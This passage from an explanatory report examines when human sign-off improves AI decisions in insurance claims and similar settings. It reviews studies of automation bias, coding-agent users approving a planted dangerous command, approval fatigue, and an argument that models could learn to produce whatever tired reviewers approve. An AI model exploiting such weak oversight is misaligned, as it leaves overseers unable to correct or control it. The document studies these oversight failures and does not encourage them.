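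One set of experiments shows the pattern especially well because only the task changed, while the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy stayed the same. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. When people had the AI's help and the final say, they were right 69% of the time, making 31 mistakes per 100 reviews compared with the AI's 27. When the task was to identify birds in photographs, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help, making 10 mistakes per 100 photographs compared with the AI's 27.

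Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This is plausible. For example, a reviewer who knows two species is more likely to notice when the AI mistakes one for the other.

On average, neither explaining the AI's output nor showing its confidence level made a significant difference. This is a problem for companies that present explanations as a safeguard, though some explanations may still help with some tasks.

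The results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular office. Researchers also chose the tasks, and a crowdworker sorting hotel reviews is a weak stand-in for a handler with ten years' experience. AI systems have improved a great deal since mid-2023. If the pattern holds, AI now outperforms its human reviewers at more tasks, and their corrections on those tasks are more likely to do harm.

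### Professionals and biased advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran an experiment with participants much more like the people who do this work. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose among applicants with or without advice from an AI.

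The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, then received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much of it to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict from an applicant's characteristics how well that person would do. The "generic" models could use gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models could not use either.

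Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. Some decided alone, some with advice from a fair model, and some with advice from a generic one. The human resources staff earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums, and the bankers earned more if theirs had paid back more. The researchers told people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, which is more warning than many real reviewers get.

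The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, while those using the fair model showed no such preference and those using the generic model tended to favour men. The generic model also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the fair model did not remove the nationality bias.

Yet the professionals followed both models only loosely. Even when the model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the model's recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Both labels seem partly right, since the professionals rejected a lot of useful advice but still let the biased advice influence them.

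EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the research, warns that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. This is fair if the comparison is with professionals who decide alone. But the choices were probably less biased than if the generic model had made them by itself, because the professionals ignored the model so often.

The researchers also deliberately gave the professionals and the models the same information, which removed one of the main reasons for having a person there. A real lender can ask why an applicant's income dropped last year. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they could contribute most through this kind of judgement about a particular person's situation. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and said that without feedback they could not tell whether their decisions had been good. If their employer's interests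 conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the employer first.

A more recent experiment at the University of Washington looks more like automation bias. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal credentials, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants chose first without AI, then with suggestions from a simulated AI that the researchers made neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions. One countermeasure reduced participants' bias, but only by 13%.

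### What people approve when they supervise coding agents

Much of the available data on people supervising AI agents comes from programming. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, long asked users by default to approve its actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. This figure is weak evidence of how carefully users read the prompts, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if that share of the actions were harmless.

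In a more useful test, Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, ostensibly for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Unless the timing was random, the late group may have included more people who clicked through prompts quickly from the start.

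The testers may also have been less careful than they would be on their own projects, where they would have more to lose. Anthropic had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly, because it published the results to explain why it was replacing most of the prompts with an automated check. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, is still convinced that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. The true catch rate would have to be far higher than the reported 13.6% to be good.

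The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some users may just prefer a different approach, so this figure doesn't measure how many errors they catch. But a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, and people evidently think about plans more than about individual commands.

Many users also turn off permission prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% have either used a setting that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows that running the agent without any manual approval becomes more common with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions do this in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%.

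Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder, a technology news site, is less favourable, noting that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. We can't tell from these figures which interpretation is right, because they don't include how many errors users missed.

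Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

Anthropic also looked at software that other companies build on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on the most complex. An AI model made these classifications from limited information, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, people seem to supervise least closely where the work is hardest to follow, partly because nobody can approve every step of a job that has thousands.

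### From programmers to claims staff

Anthropic warns that its findings about Claude Code may not apply to other kinds of work, and handling claims differs from programming in several ways.

A programmer usually supervises an agent on her own project. If it deletes the wrong file, she may find out within the hour, and she will be more careful next time. If a handler approves a wrong refusal, the driver may give up without appealing, and in that case the handler never learns that she made a mistake. The handler gets much less practice at recognising errors, however many cases she sees.

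A wrongful refusal may also be harder to spot than a dangerous command. Someone who can read the command can see the danger, but the refusal may look exactly like a correct one, because the problem is a letter that nobody attached to the file. This suggests that a handler who relies on what is on her screen could do even worse than the testers did.

On the other hand, a claim is a complete case about a person, so reviewing it is more like reviewing a plan than approving one command in a long series. Reviewing claims is also the handler's job, whereas approval prompts interrupt a programmer's work. A handler with time and a manageable number of cases could well catch far more than 13.6% of errors, but one working at the speed that former Cigna doctors describe could not.

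The percentages from coding don't apply to insurance claims, but the decline with repetition probably does, because nothing about it seems specific to code. Insurers could test this by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many their staff catch.

### Does overseeing a machine make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." They think the way companies now build and use agents wears away the abilities that supervision requires.

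Their argument is roughly that an agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can read them, so its supervisor starts to take shortcuts. Because the agent does the work, she gets less practice and gradually loses track of what the agent is doing. She then approves things she would once have questioned. Developers may treat her approvals as a sign of success and train the next version on them. That version could learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

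The support for these steps is uneven. The evidence cited for the shortcuts is a study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) of experienced developers working with coding agents. The developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is direct evidence about people supervising agents, although Passi also co-wrote the argument it supports. The shortcuts may also often be sensible, since nobody can read everything.

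The claim about losing track rests partly on older research on automation. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the "out-of-the-loop performance problem," in which people become passive monitors, understand the situation less well, and struggle when they have to take over.

The most relevant study cited on loss of skill is by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), on doctors at several centres who used AI during colonoscopies (bowel examinations). It raises the concern that doctors get worse at the examination after getting used to the AI's help. The comparison with fraud investigators is reasonable because both groups are professionals looking for rare problems. But the study was observational, and other changes at the clinics could explain some of the results.

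Some of the other evidence is much weaker. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite a study that found less connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is different from checking one. They also cite personal accounts of how dull the work is, including an anonymous Reddit post. Those accounts seem plausible, but they can't show how many errors people miss.

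Many of these studies are about people who use AI to do a task, and few are about people whose job is to oversee it. The evidence therefore better supports the narrower claim that relying on AI for a task can weaken the skills needed to check the AI's work. If so, an insurer could protect a handler's judgement by having her settle some claims without AI. Fatigue within a shift is a separate problem. If it explains the falling catch rate in Anthropic's test, rest might reverse much of the decline, but it would not restore a skill lost over several years.

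The last step, in which training rewards careless approval, is a prediction that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call a "potential" feedback loop. It deserves attention even without a demonstrated case, because it could happen without bad intentions if a developer measures success by approvals.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to treat search results with some scepticism. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for anyone to adapt in time. They are right that agents are harder to supervise, but people seem to be adapting in some way. Anthropic's experienced users changed how they supervise agents, though nobody knows whether the new way catches more mistakes.

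Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi agree that these are necessary, but point out that people rarely study explanations closely, and that an explanation can itself be wrong and anchor the reviewer's judgment. The pooled experiments support this view, since explanations made no significant difference on average.

### When a reviewer helps

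People do sometimes correct machines' mistakes. The generally pessimistic article in The Parliament Magazine mentions UK child welfare experts who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice, and people who took over from autonomous cars that were getting into danger. Michigan's agency also reversed some of its fraud findings after it reached the claimant. If our handler calls the garage, she will learn that the repair costs €1,900, even if she is tired and the software read a different figure.

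Whether a reviewer reduces the number of errors depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she spoils. She reduces errors only if

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a system drafts 1,000 refusals and 200 are wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the wrong ones and wrongly changes 4% of the right ones fixes 120 errors and adds 32, so her review is worthwhile. If the insurer then improves the system so that only 50 refusals are wrong, the same reviewer, with the same rates, fixes 30 errors and adds 38, so her review now does more harm than good. In practice, her catch rate would probably fall too, because she would have less reason to expect an error.

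However, the calculation counts all errors equally, as accuracy scores usually do. The 30 corrections spare 30 people a wrongful refusal, while the 38 new errors are payments to people who weren't entitled to them. Many people would accept that trade, though the insurer might not, and honest customers would pay for some of it through their premiums. A reviewer who lowers accuracy can still be worth having if she mostly prevents the more serious kind of error. The trade looks much worse if she can also turn approvals into refusals.

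How people and machines divide the work also matters. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. The pairs did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.22), but with so few results the true effect could easily be zero or negative. Dividing the work this way is still attractive for insurance claims, where software can read the documents while the handler calls the garage.

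There is better evidence for making people think before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that interfaces that force people to engage with a decision can reduce overreliance on AI. People may like these interfaces less, which is a problem for companies that choose software based on staff preference.

A fraud investigator who can interview the driver and inspect the car has a good chance of improving on a fraud score, because she can collect evidence the model never had. An underwriter who approves one price at a time usually has no new evidence, and she is unlikely to predict the cost of a driver's future claims better than a model fitted to thousands of past claims. If she adjusts the quotes by instinct, she will probably make them less accurate.

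## When should a decision run without a person's sign-off?

A reviewer who fixes more errors than she adds can still cost an insurer more than she saves. To decide whether a sign-off is worth having, the insurer has to put a value on each kind of error and on the reviewer's time. The basic method comes from 1950s work on machines that read printed letters.

### From smudged letters to doubtful claims

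A reading machine sometimes can't distinguish an O from a Q because the print is worn or the equipment is noisy. It can guess or reject the letter and leave it to a person. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), Chow assigned a penalty to each possible result and looked for the policy with the lowest expected penalty. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), he worked out how the error rate depends on how often the machine rejects letters.

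The simplest version is Chow's rule. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and a rejection, where the machine declines to answer, carries a penalty of *c*. The machine should answer if its chance of being wrong is below *c*, and reject otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the machine answers whenever it is more than 80% sure. For a yes-or-no question, *c* has to be below 0.5, as the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out. Above that, a coin toss, which is wrong half the time, would carry a smaller average penalty than a rejection.

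Chow's rule gives a rejection the same penalty whoever receives the case. Research on *learning to defer* also considers how well that person decides. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, jointly train a model that makes decisions and a "rejector" that picks the cases to hand over. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, write that the expert may beat even the best possible model because she may have information that the model doesn't.

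Putting these ideas together, an insurer should have a person review a decision if

*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the software's output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output, and *f* is the chance that she makes a right one wrong. *L* is the loss that a correction avoids, *M* is the loss caused by making a right output wrong, and *c* is the cost of the review.

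### Two invented claims

Suppose an insurer's software is wrong on 3% of claims. A handler corrects 60% of the wrong outputs and wrongly changes 0.5% of the right ones, and each review costs £8 of her time. These figures are made up. For simplicity, assume that wrongly paying or wrongly refusing a claim costs the amount of the claim.

| | £200 payment | £5,000 denial | £5,000 denial, *f* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
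| Gain from errors corrected | £3.60 | £90.00 | £90.00 |
| Loss from right outputs spoiled | £0.97 | £24.25 | £97.00 |
| Gain from review, before its cost | £2.63 | £65.75 | −£7.00 |
| Gain after the £8 cost | −£5.37 | £57.75 | −£15.00 |

The payment can run alone, and a person should review the denial. With these numbers, review starts to pay for itself at about £608.

In the last column, the handler wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs instead of 0.5%. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 32 to 1, so this increase makes reviewing the denial a waste of money.

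An insurer with a reliable estimate of *p*, the chance of error, for each claim can be more selective. It should review a £200 payment only if *p* is above about 7.4%, but a £5,000 denial if *p* is above about 1.1%.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested a similar rule on real data, though the data were about a river. Their model uses weather and flow measurements to judge whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They set a penalty of 100 for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert's review. If the expert is always right, she should check a "not too warm" verdict when its chance of error is above 1%, but a "too warm" verdict only when that chance is above 33%.

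With no review, the model's errors caused a loss of about 2.6 units a day. Using Chow's rule to pick days for review reduced the loss to 0.42. Yu and colleagues also tried a fully automatic version that declared a day warm on much weaker evidence, which reduced the loss to 0.60. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing the safer answer when in doubt. An insurer can do the same by paying small claims for which the software's result is uncertain, as Cigna often did before PxDx made refusals cheap.

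The experts in that test were simulated and, for these figures, always right. When Yu and colleagues let them make mistakes, review raised accuracy only if the experts were right more than about 93% of the time, because the model was already right on 93% of the days it handed over to them.

### Whose loss counts?

The answer depends heavily on *L* and *M*, which are partly moral judgements. Losing £5,000 matters more to most drivers than to their insurer. If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful payment of the same size, *L* for the denial rises to £10,000. Even the reviewer who spoils 2% of correct outputs is then worth having, because she adds £83 before her cost is subtracted.

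An insurer that counts only its own money gets a very different result. When the handler corrects a wrongful refusal, the company has to pay £5,000. If she left the refusal in place, perhaps 5% of customers would appeal successfully, and each appeal might cost the company £5,500 including staff time, an average loss of £275 per refusal. Correcting the error therefore costs the company £4,725 more than leaving it, so *L* is negative and no reviewer, however good, is worth hiring.

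Real insurers also worry about their reputation and regulators, and many surely want to treat customers fairly. But a company that leaves out its customers' losses can still honestly report that it weighed the costs of review and found automatic refusals better. Anyone who reads such an analysis should check what the company used for *L*.

### What the insurer has to measure

The probabilities are hard to get right too. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are estimates, which they nearly always are. A model that is reliable in one place can also be often wrong in another. The model that Yu and colleagues used was wrong between 34% and 83% of the time at ten other river stations.

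They had added a check that compares each new case with the model's training data. It flagged every day at all ten stations as unfamiliar and sent them all to review. An insurer could use a similar check to pick out unfamiliar claims, such as those for a new type of vehicle. It would not help with claims that look familiar but now mean something different, such as a repair invoice from a garage that has recently started to inflate its bills.

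Reliable figures for *d* and *f* are scarce. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for research on fraud review, contains the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts because large sets of real reviewers' decisions are unavailable or expensive. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) reports a method that cut the cost of fraud errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods, using teams of nine synthetic analysts. The result is encouraging for the method, but it is weak evidence of what an insurer would save with its own staff. The insurer could measure its staff's *d* and *f* with planted errors.

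The reviewer's time is also limited, so each case she takes displaces another. If one fraud analyst is better than all her colleagues, *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) recommends giving her only the hardest cases, where the others are most likely to go wrong, rather than sending her everything, as a simple system would. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns of approval fatigue in its discussion of when AI agents should pause for approval. Adding the £200 payments to the handler's queue could therefore lower *d* for the £5,000 denials.

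Shortening reviews reduces *c*, but usually *d* too. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes Nevada's plan to use AI to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes, with a human referee signing each one. Some of those three hours presumably go on typing, which could be cut without weakening the review. But a referee can't read a long hearing transcript in five minutes, so she would have to largely trust the software's account of it.

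*When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) suggests a better way to save time. The AI assesses several factors in a case, and a rule picks out the few that a person should assess too. In the driver's case, the photo of the estimate is blurred, so the handler might check only the repair cost and leave the dates and registration number to the software.

### What a fraud flag is good for

Most of the claims that a fraud model flags can be honest, as the earlier example of 10,000 claims showed. In a larger example, also invented, 1% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

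| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

A flag raises the chance of fraud from 1% to about 15%, which justifies a question to the driver but not a refusal.

If the average claim is £2,000, refusing every flagged claim would stop £1.8 million of fraud but withhold £9.9 million from honest customers. An £8 inquiry into each flag would cost the insurer £46,800 in total, which is easy to justify even if the inquiries were fairly unsuccessful.

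To be 95% sure of fraud after a flag, the investigator needs further evidence that is about 100 times as likely to turn up in a fraudulent claim as in an honest one. A repair invoice from a garage that doesn't exist might be enough. Rereading the same file wouldn't be, nor would running a second model on the same data, since anything that caused an error in the first model would probably cause the same error in the second.

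Automatic refusals would also make it harder to find out how often the model is wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* gives the example of a shop that eventually learns whether a card purchase was fraudulent, but only if it lets the purchase through. An insurer that refuses every flagged claim has the same problem, and the few customers who appeal are a poor sample. The insurer would need to investigate a random selection of flagged claims thoroughly and pay the honest ones.

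### Half a million small overcharges

With prices, one person could review all the cases at once. Suppose a fault adds 2% to the price of 500,000 policies that should cost £600 each. Each customer overpays by £12, which comes to £6 million in total.

Reviewing every quote at £8 would cost £4 million. This isn't worthwhile even though *p* is now 100%, because £612 is a believable price for car insurance and so *d* is close to zero. Even if a reviewer caught 5% of the overcharges, the average gain would be only 60p a quote.

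The formula gives a better answer when the case under review is the whole price list. Say there is a 3% chance of such a fault in any year, and an analyst who compares thousands of quotes with expected claims has a 90% chance of finding it. Her work is worth £162,000 a year, ignoring false alarms, and might cost £20,000. She should do much of it before the insurer releases new prices, because customers will already have paid by the time she sees the annual accounts.

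### Which decisions can run alone?

Several practical tests follow from the formula. Some insurers already use a version of them. In a panel discussion published by Mint, an Indian newspaper, an executive at the insurer IndiaFirst Life said that the company was introducing AI agents where there were enough transactions and where it could reverse the decisions. Another speaker, from the consultancy PwC, suggested risk thresholds above which claims go to a person. (The panel also included an executive from Salesforce, which is supplying the agents.)

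A decision that is easy to undo has a smaller *L*. If an agent records the wrong phone number, the customer can correct it in a minute. But the reversal has to come in time to be useful. A patient who wins an appeal after seven months may get all his money back, but he has gone seven months without it. A fraud flag that has spread to other companies is even harder to undo.

Who bears the harm matters as well as how large it is. An insurer that overpays a claim loses its own money, and its accountants are likely to notice. If it underpays, the customer bears the loss, perhaps without knowing there was a mistake. Underpayment therefore needs stronger safeguards, even when the sums are equal.

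An appeal also reduces *L*, but only for people who use it. If half of the wrongly refused customers appeal and 80% of those win, the group recovers 40% of the money. *L* for the £5,000 denial falls to £3,000, and a review is still worth £29.75 before its cost. At Cigna's estimated appeal rate of 5%, the group would recover only 4%, so appeals would barely change the case for a sign-off.

Someone also has to be able to measure the errors. If the insurer doesn't know *p* and has no plan to find out, it has no basis for calling a decision safe to automate. It can start with people approving everything, compare their decisions with the software's, and remove the sign-off once it has a reasonable sample.

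Finally, errors may share a cause. An error rate of 3% could mean a few unrelated mistakes every day, or no mistakes for most of the year and then eleven days when every output is wrong. The formula gives the same average loss for both, but the second pattern can hurt thousands of people before anyone reacts. Reviewers may also miss the errors for the same reason the software does, as Michigan's staff did when they confirmed averaged wages. An insurer can limit the damage by releasing a new rule to a few hundred customers first and by halting it automatically if refusals suddenly rise.

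For our driver, these tests suggest roughly the following:

| Decision | Run it alone? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a small claim in full | Yes | Random checks for fraud |
| Routing a claim | Yes | An alarm when a claim has waited too long |
| Flagging possible fraud | Yes, to start an inquiry | No refusal on the flag alone |
| Quoting a price | Yes | Comparison of many quotes before and after release |
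| Refusing a large claim | No | A reviewer who can seek new facts |
| Closing a file because the driver didn't reply | No, if money is at stake | The same review as for a refusal |

A particular insurer's numbers could change any of these answers. For instance, a refusal under a fixed rule may not need a sign-off if the rule is clear, the facts are certain and the amount is small.

### Paying automatically and refusing by hand

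A common proposal is to let software approve claims but require a person to sign off on denials. Several insurers describe a similar rule, and American lawmakers have written versions of it into rules for health insurance. It fits the formula fairly well, because wrongful denials tend to be the errors that do the most harm and that customers have the least power to correct.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, is sceptical even of this limited form of review. He describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Her case seems to favour human review, but people whom the system correctly refused will also ask for it, and some of them will win. Huq calls these people Elizabeth Taylors, and doubts that officials can reliably tell them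 from people like Catherine. He also expects money and education to influence who appeals.

The last point is a good reason for the insurer to review every large refusal without waiting for a request, because a review then doesn't depend on whether the customer has the confidence or free time to ask for one. Cases like Elizabeth's still add a cost, which the formula includes as *f* × *M*. With the numbers above, that cost doesn't outweigh the benefit, but with other numbers it could.

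Huq also argues that a reviewer often has nothing to add, because the law lists the only facts that count. This is true if the facts in the file are right. A rule that refuses repairs above €5,000 may leave no room for discretion, but someone still needs to notice that our driver's estimate was €1,900, not the €7,900 in the file.

A more practical worry is fraud, because dishonest customers can learn what gets through when software approves claims by itself. Suppose that, in the example of 100,000 claims, fraud doubles to 2% and the model now catches only 70% of it, so it misses 600 fraudulent claims instead of 100. At £200 a claim, that costs £120,000, while reviewing all the unflagged claims would cost about £750,000, so the insurer should accept the loss. At £5,000 a claim, the missed fraud comes to £3 million, and the reviews would pay for themselves if they stopped more than a quarter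 of it. Large approvals may therefore need a person's sign-off too. For small ones, random checks are cheaper and make it harder for a fraudster to be sure of getting through.

The proposal can also cause delays. Suppose the software recommends 10,000 refusals a year, and two handlers each review 20 a day for 220 days. They will review 8,800 and end the year with a backlog of 1,200, which is a six-week wait. Customers who should have been paid have to wait too. If the recommendations come from fraud flags like those above, most of the people waiting are honest.

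The insurer could help customers by paying any small claim automatically if nobody confirms the refusal within ten days. It could also pay the undisputed part of a larger claim at once, so that the driver can rent a car while the handler checks the rest.

The line between approving and refusing isn't always clear either. If the driver claims €1,900 and the software pays €1,200, the company might record an approval. It would be safer to count any payment below the amount claimed as a refusal of the difference, and to count a closed file or endless requests for documents as refusals too. Otherwise, managers who want to avoid the review can easily do so.

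Outside insurance, an approval can do harm. A lender may approve a loan that the borrower can't repay. A benefits agency may approve too large a payment and demand the money back two years later, after the family has spent it. Approving these decisions automatically is a poor shortcut, and the lender or agency has to estimate the losses from both wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

With those changes, the proposal is a sensible starting point for insurance claims. The insurer should still check a sample of approvals, because reviewing only refusals would miss the software's mistakes in the claims it approves.

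### Is there a right to a human decision?

This section has so far treated a sign-off as a way to avoid losses. But some people believe that everyone is entitled to have a human make serious decisions about them, even if the human is less accurate. European data protection law contains a version of this right. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that nobody should persuade vulnerable people to give up basic rights on the grounds that a utilitarian calculation shows they would be better off. On this view, the formula above is the wrong way to decide whether a person should sign off.

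Huq examines the main reasons for such a right and rejects each of them. He takes the right to mean a human judgement after the machine has classified somebody, because people are already involved in designing every system. He writes about governments, but most of the discussion applies to insurers too.

The most familiar argument for human sign-off is probably the appeal to dignity. A driver accused of fraud may want to explain herself to someone who knows what an accusation feels like. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which those who would replace flawed humans with machines fail to take into account.

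Huq replies that meeting a human decision-maker can be humiliating. A busy official may judge the applicant in minutes, dislike her, or discuss her failings in front of others. Some people would rather deal with an impersonal system. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese agrees in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, and adds that people often wait years for a human decision from a government agency. He mentions eBay, where buyers and sellers can settle disputes through a fully automated system. Those who have used it are more inclined to return to eBay than customers who never had a dispute.

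The eBay example shows that people can be content without a human involved, at least in a dispute over a parcel. It may also reflect who uses the tool, since frequent customers have more disputes. An accusation of fraud is much more serious. The argument about humiliation still counts against a rule that forces everyone to see an official, but it is weaker against offering the choice, because anyone who prefers the machine could decline to see one.

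A related argument is that everyone should have the chance to be heard, because the driver may know something that the form left out, such as that the garage sent the wrong estimate. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* accepts that humans can respond to new arguments in ways that a mechanical process cannot, but warns that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. Newer AI systems can take in an explanation in ordinary language, which weakens the contrast. They still can't make an exception unless somebody has given them the authority, and a junior handler often can't either.

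A human reviewer can also use discretion. A customer who missed a deadline because her father was dying has no case under the rules, but a person might excuse her. Huq answers that nobody is entitled to mercy, by definition. That seems right, but one can still think the customer should be able to ask someone who has the power to grant it. Automatic refusals remove that chance unless the company deliberately keeps it.

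But discretion has a poor record in some places. In 2005, the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more freedom. Huq reports that differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and that some studies also found larger racial disparities. He also cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overruling them. Treating cases consistently is a form of fairness, and the people who benefit from a handler's sympathy may not be the most deserving.

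A better argument concerns blame. Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. If the screen wasn't blue, the owner was merely unlucky, but the friend's mistake suggests a problem with her eyesight. The cases differ because only the friend's evidence depends on what was on the screen.

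A fraud score is like the owner's belief. It may show that 95% of similar claims are fraudulent without showing anything about what this driver did. That might be enough to set a price, which is a prediction, but a finding of fraud is a statement about her past conduct. Huq sees the difference but thinks it mainly concerns deterrence, which is the state's interest rather than hers. He also replies that machines can use evidence about an individual and that humans often rely on generalisations. That reply is hard to answer, and it suggests that the driver is owed a decision based on evidence about her own claim, whether a person or a machine assesses it.

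### Better machines or better appeals?

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the system should meet common industry standards and not rely on flawed training data. He would fund testing of the whole system before reviews of individual decisions, which may keep a bad system in use by correcting its individual results.

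This would help the customers who each overpaid £12 more than a sign-off would, but it offers less to someone in Catherine Taylor's position. Huq says the question is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made an error in her case. It would be hard to tell that to someone who has lost her housing assistance because of a false record that one official could correct.

Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the right has failed both to ensure accurate decisions and to protect dignity. He would involve people before, after and above the loop rather than rely on a general right to have someone in it.

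In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) focus on what happens after a decision. They want an individual right to challenge AI decisions in the United States, in addition to rules for whole systems. They classify possible designs by whether the law sets precise rules or looser standards, and by whether it mainly prescribes a procedure or also grants substantive rights. A precise procedure might give the insurer 14 days to answer a challenge. A substantive right might entitle the driver to payment if the insurer can't show that its refusal was correct, which would help her much more.

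Individual challenges can also improve the system. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors that affect many people. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help find such problems, but he thinks other tests would find them better. Robodebt showed that a right to contest does little for everybody else unless someone has to change the rule after a challenge succeeds.

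Whether appeals can replace a sign-off depends mostly on how many people appeal. If the invented insurer makes 10,000 refusals a year and 300 are wrong, a handler who reviews them all and corrects 60% of the errors helps 180 people, at a cost of £80,000. If appeals succeed 80% of the time for people who were wrongly refused, 225 of the 300 would have to appeal for the same number to be helped. If only 5% of them appeal, 12 people get their money.

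An insurer that wants to rely on appeals therefore has to make them very easy. It could put a button in the refusal message, let the driver explain in her own words, and have a person reply within days. Appeals have an advantage over sign-offs because the driver brings new facts and the reviewer doesn't have to guess which of 10,000 files contains a mistake.

An appeal after the decision may be enough for small refusals. It works less well when an insurer accuses a driver of fraud, because other companies may act on the accusation before she knows she needs to appeal. She should get to answer the accusation before the insurer makes a finding, and someone who can check her answer should then sign off on the finding.

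## What would make a person's review meaningful?

A sign-off on a fraud finding protects the driver only if the reviewer could realistically have decided otherwise. Suppose the insurer's model scores the driver's claim at 0.83 for fraud, so an investigator opens her file. The score is high mainly because software misread the garage's €1,900 estimate as €7,900, far too much for the damage in the photographs. The investigator's screen shows the score, a few reasons for it, and two buttons marked "Confirm" and "Clear". Whichever button the investigator clicks, the insurer can record that a person reviewed the flag.

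### Four conditions for the reviewer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person is effective at this if and only if she meets four conditions.

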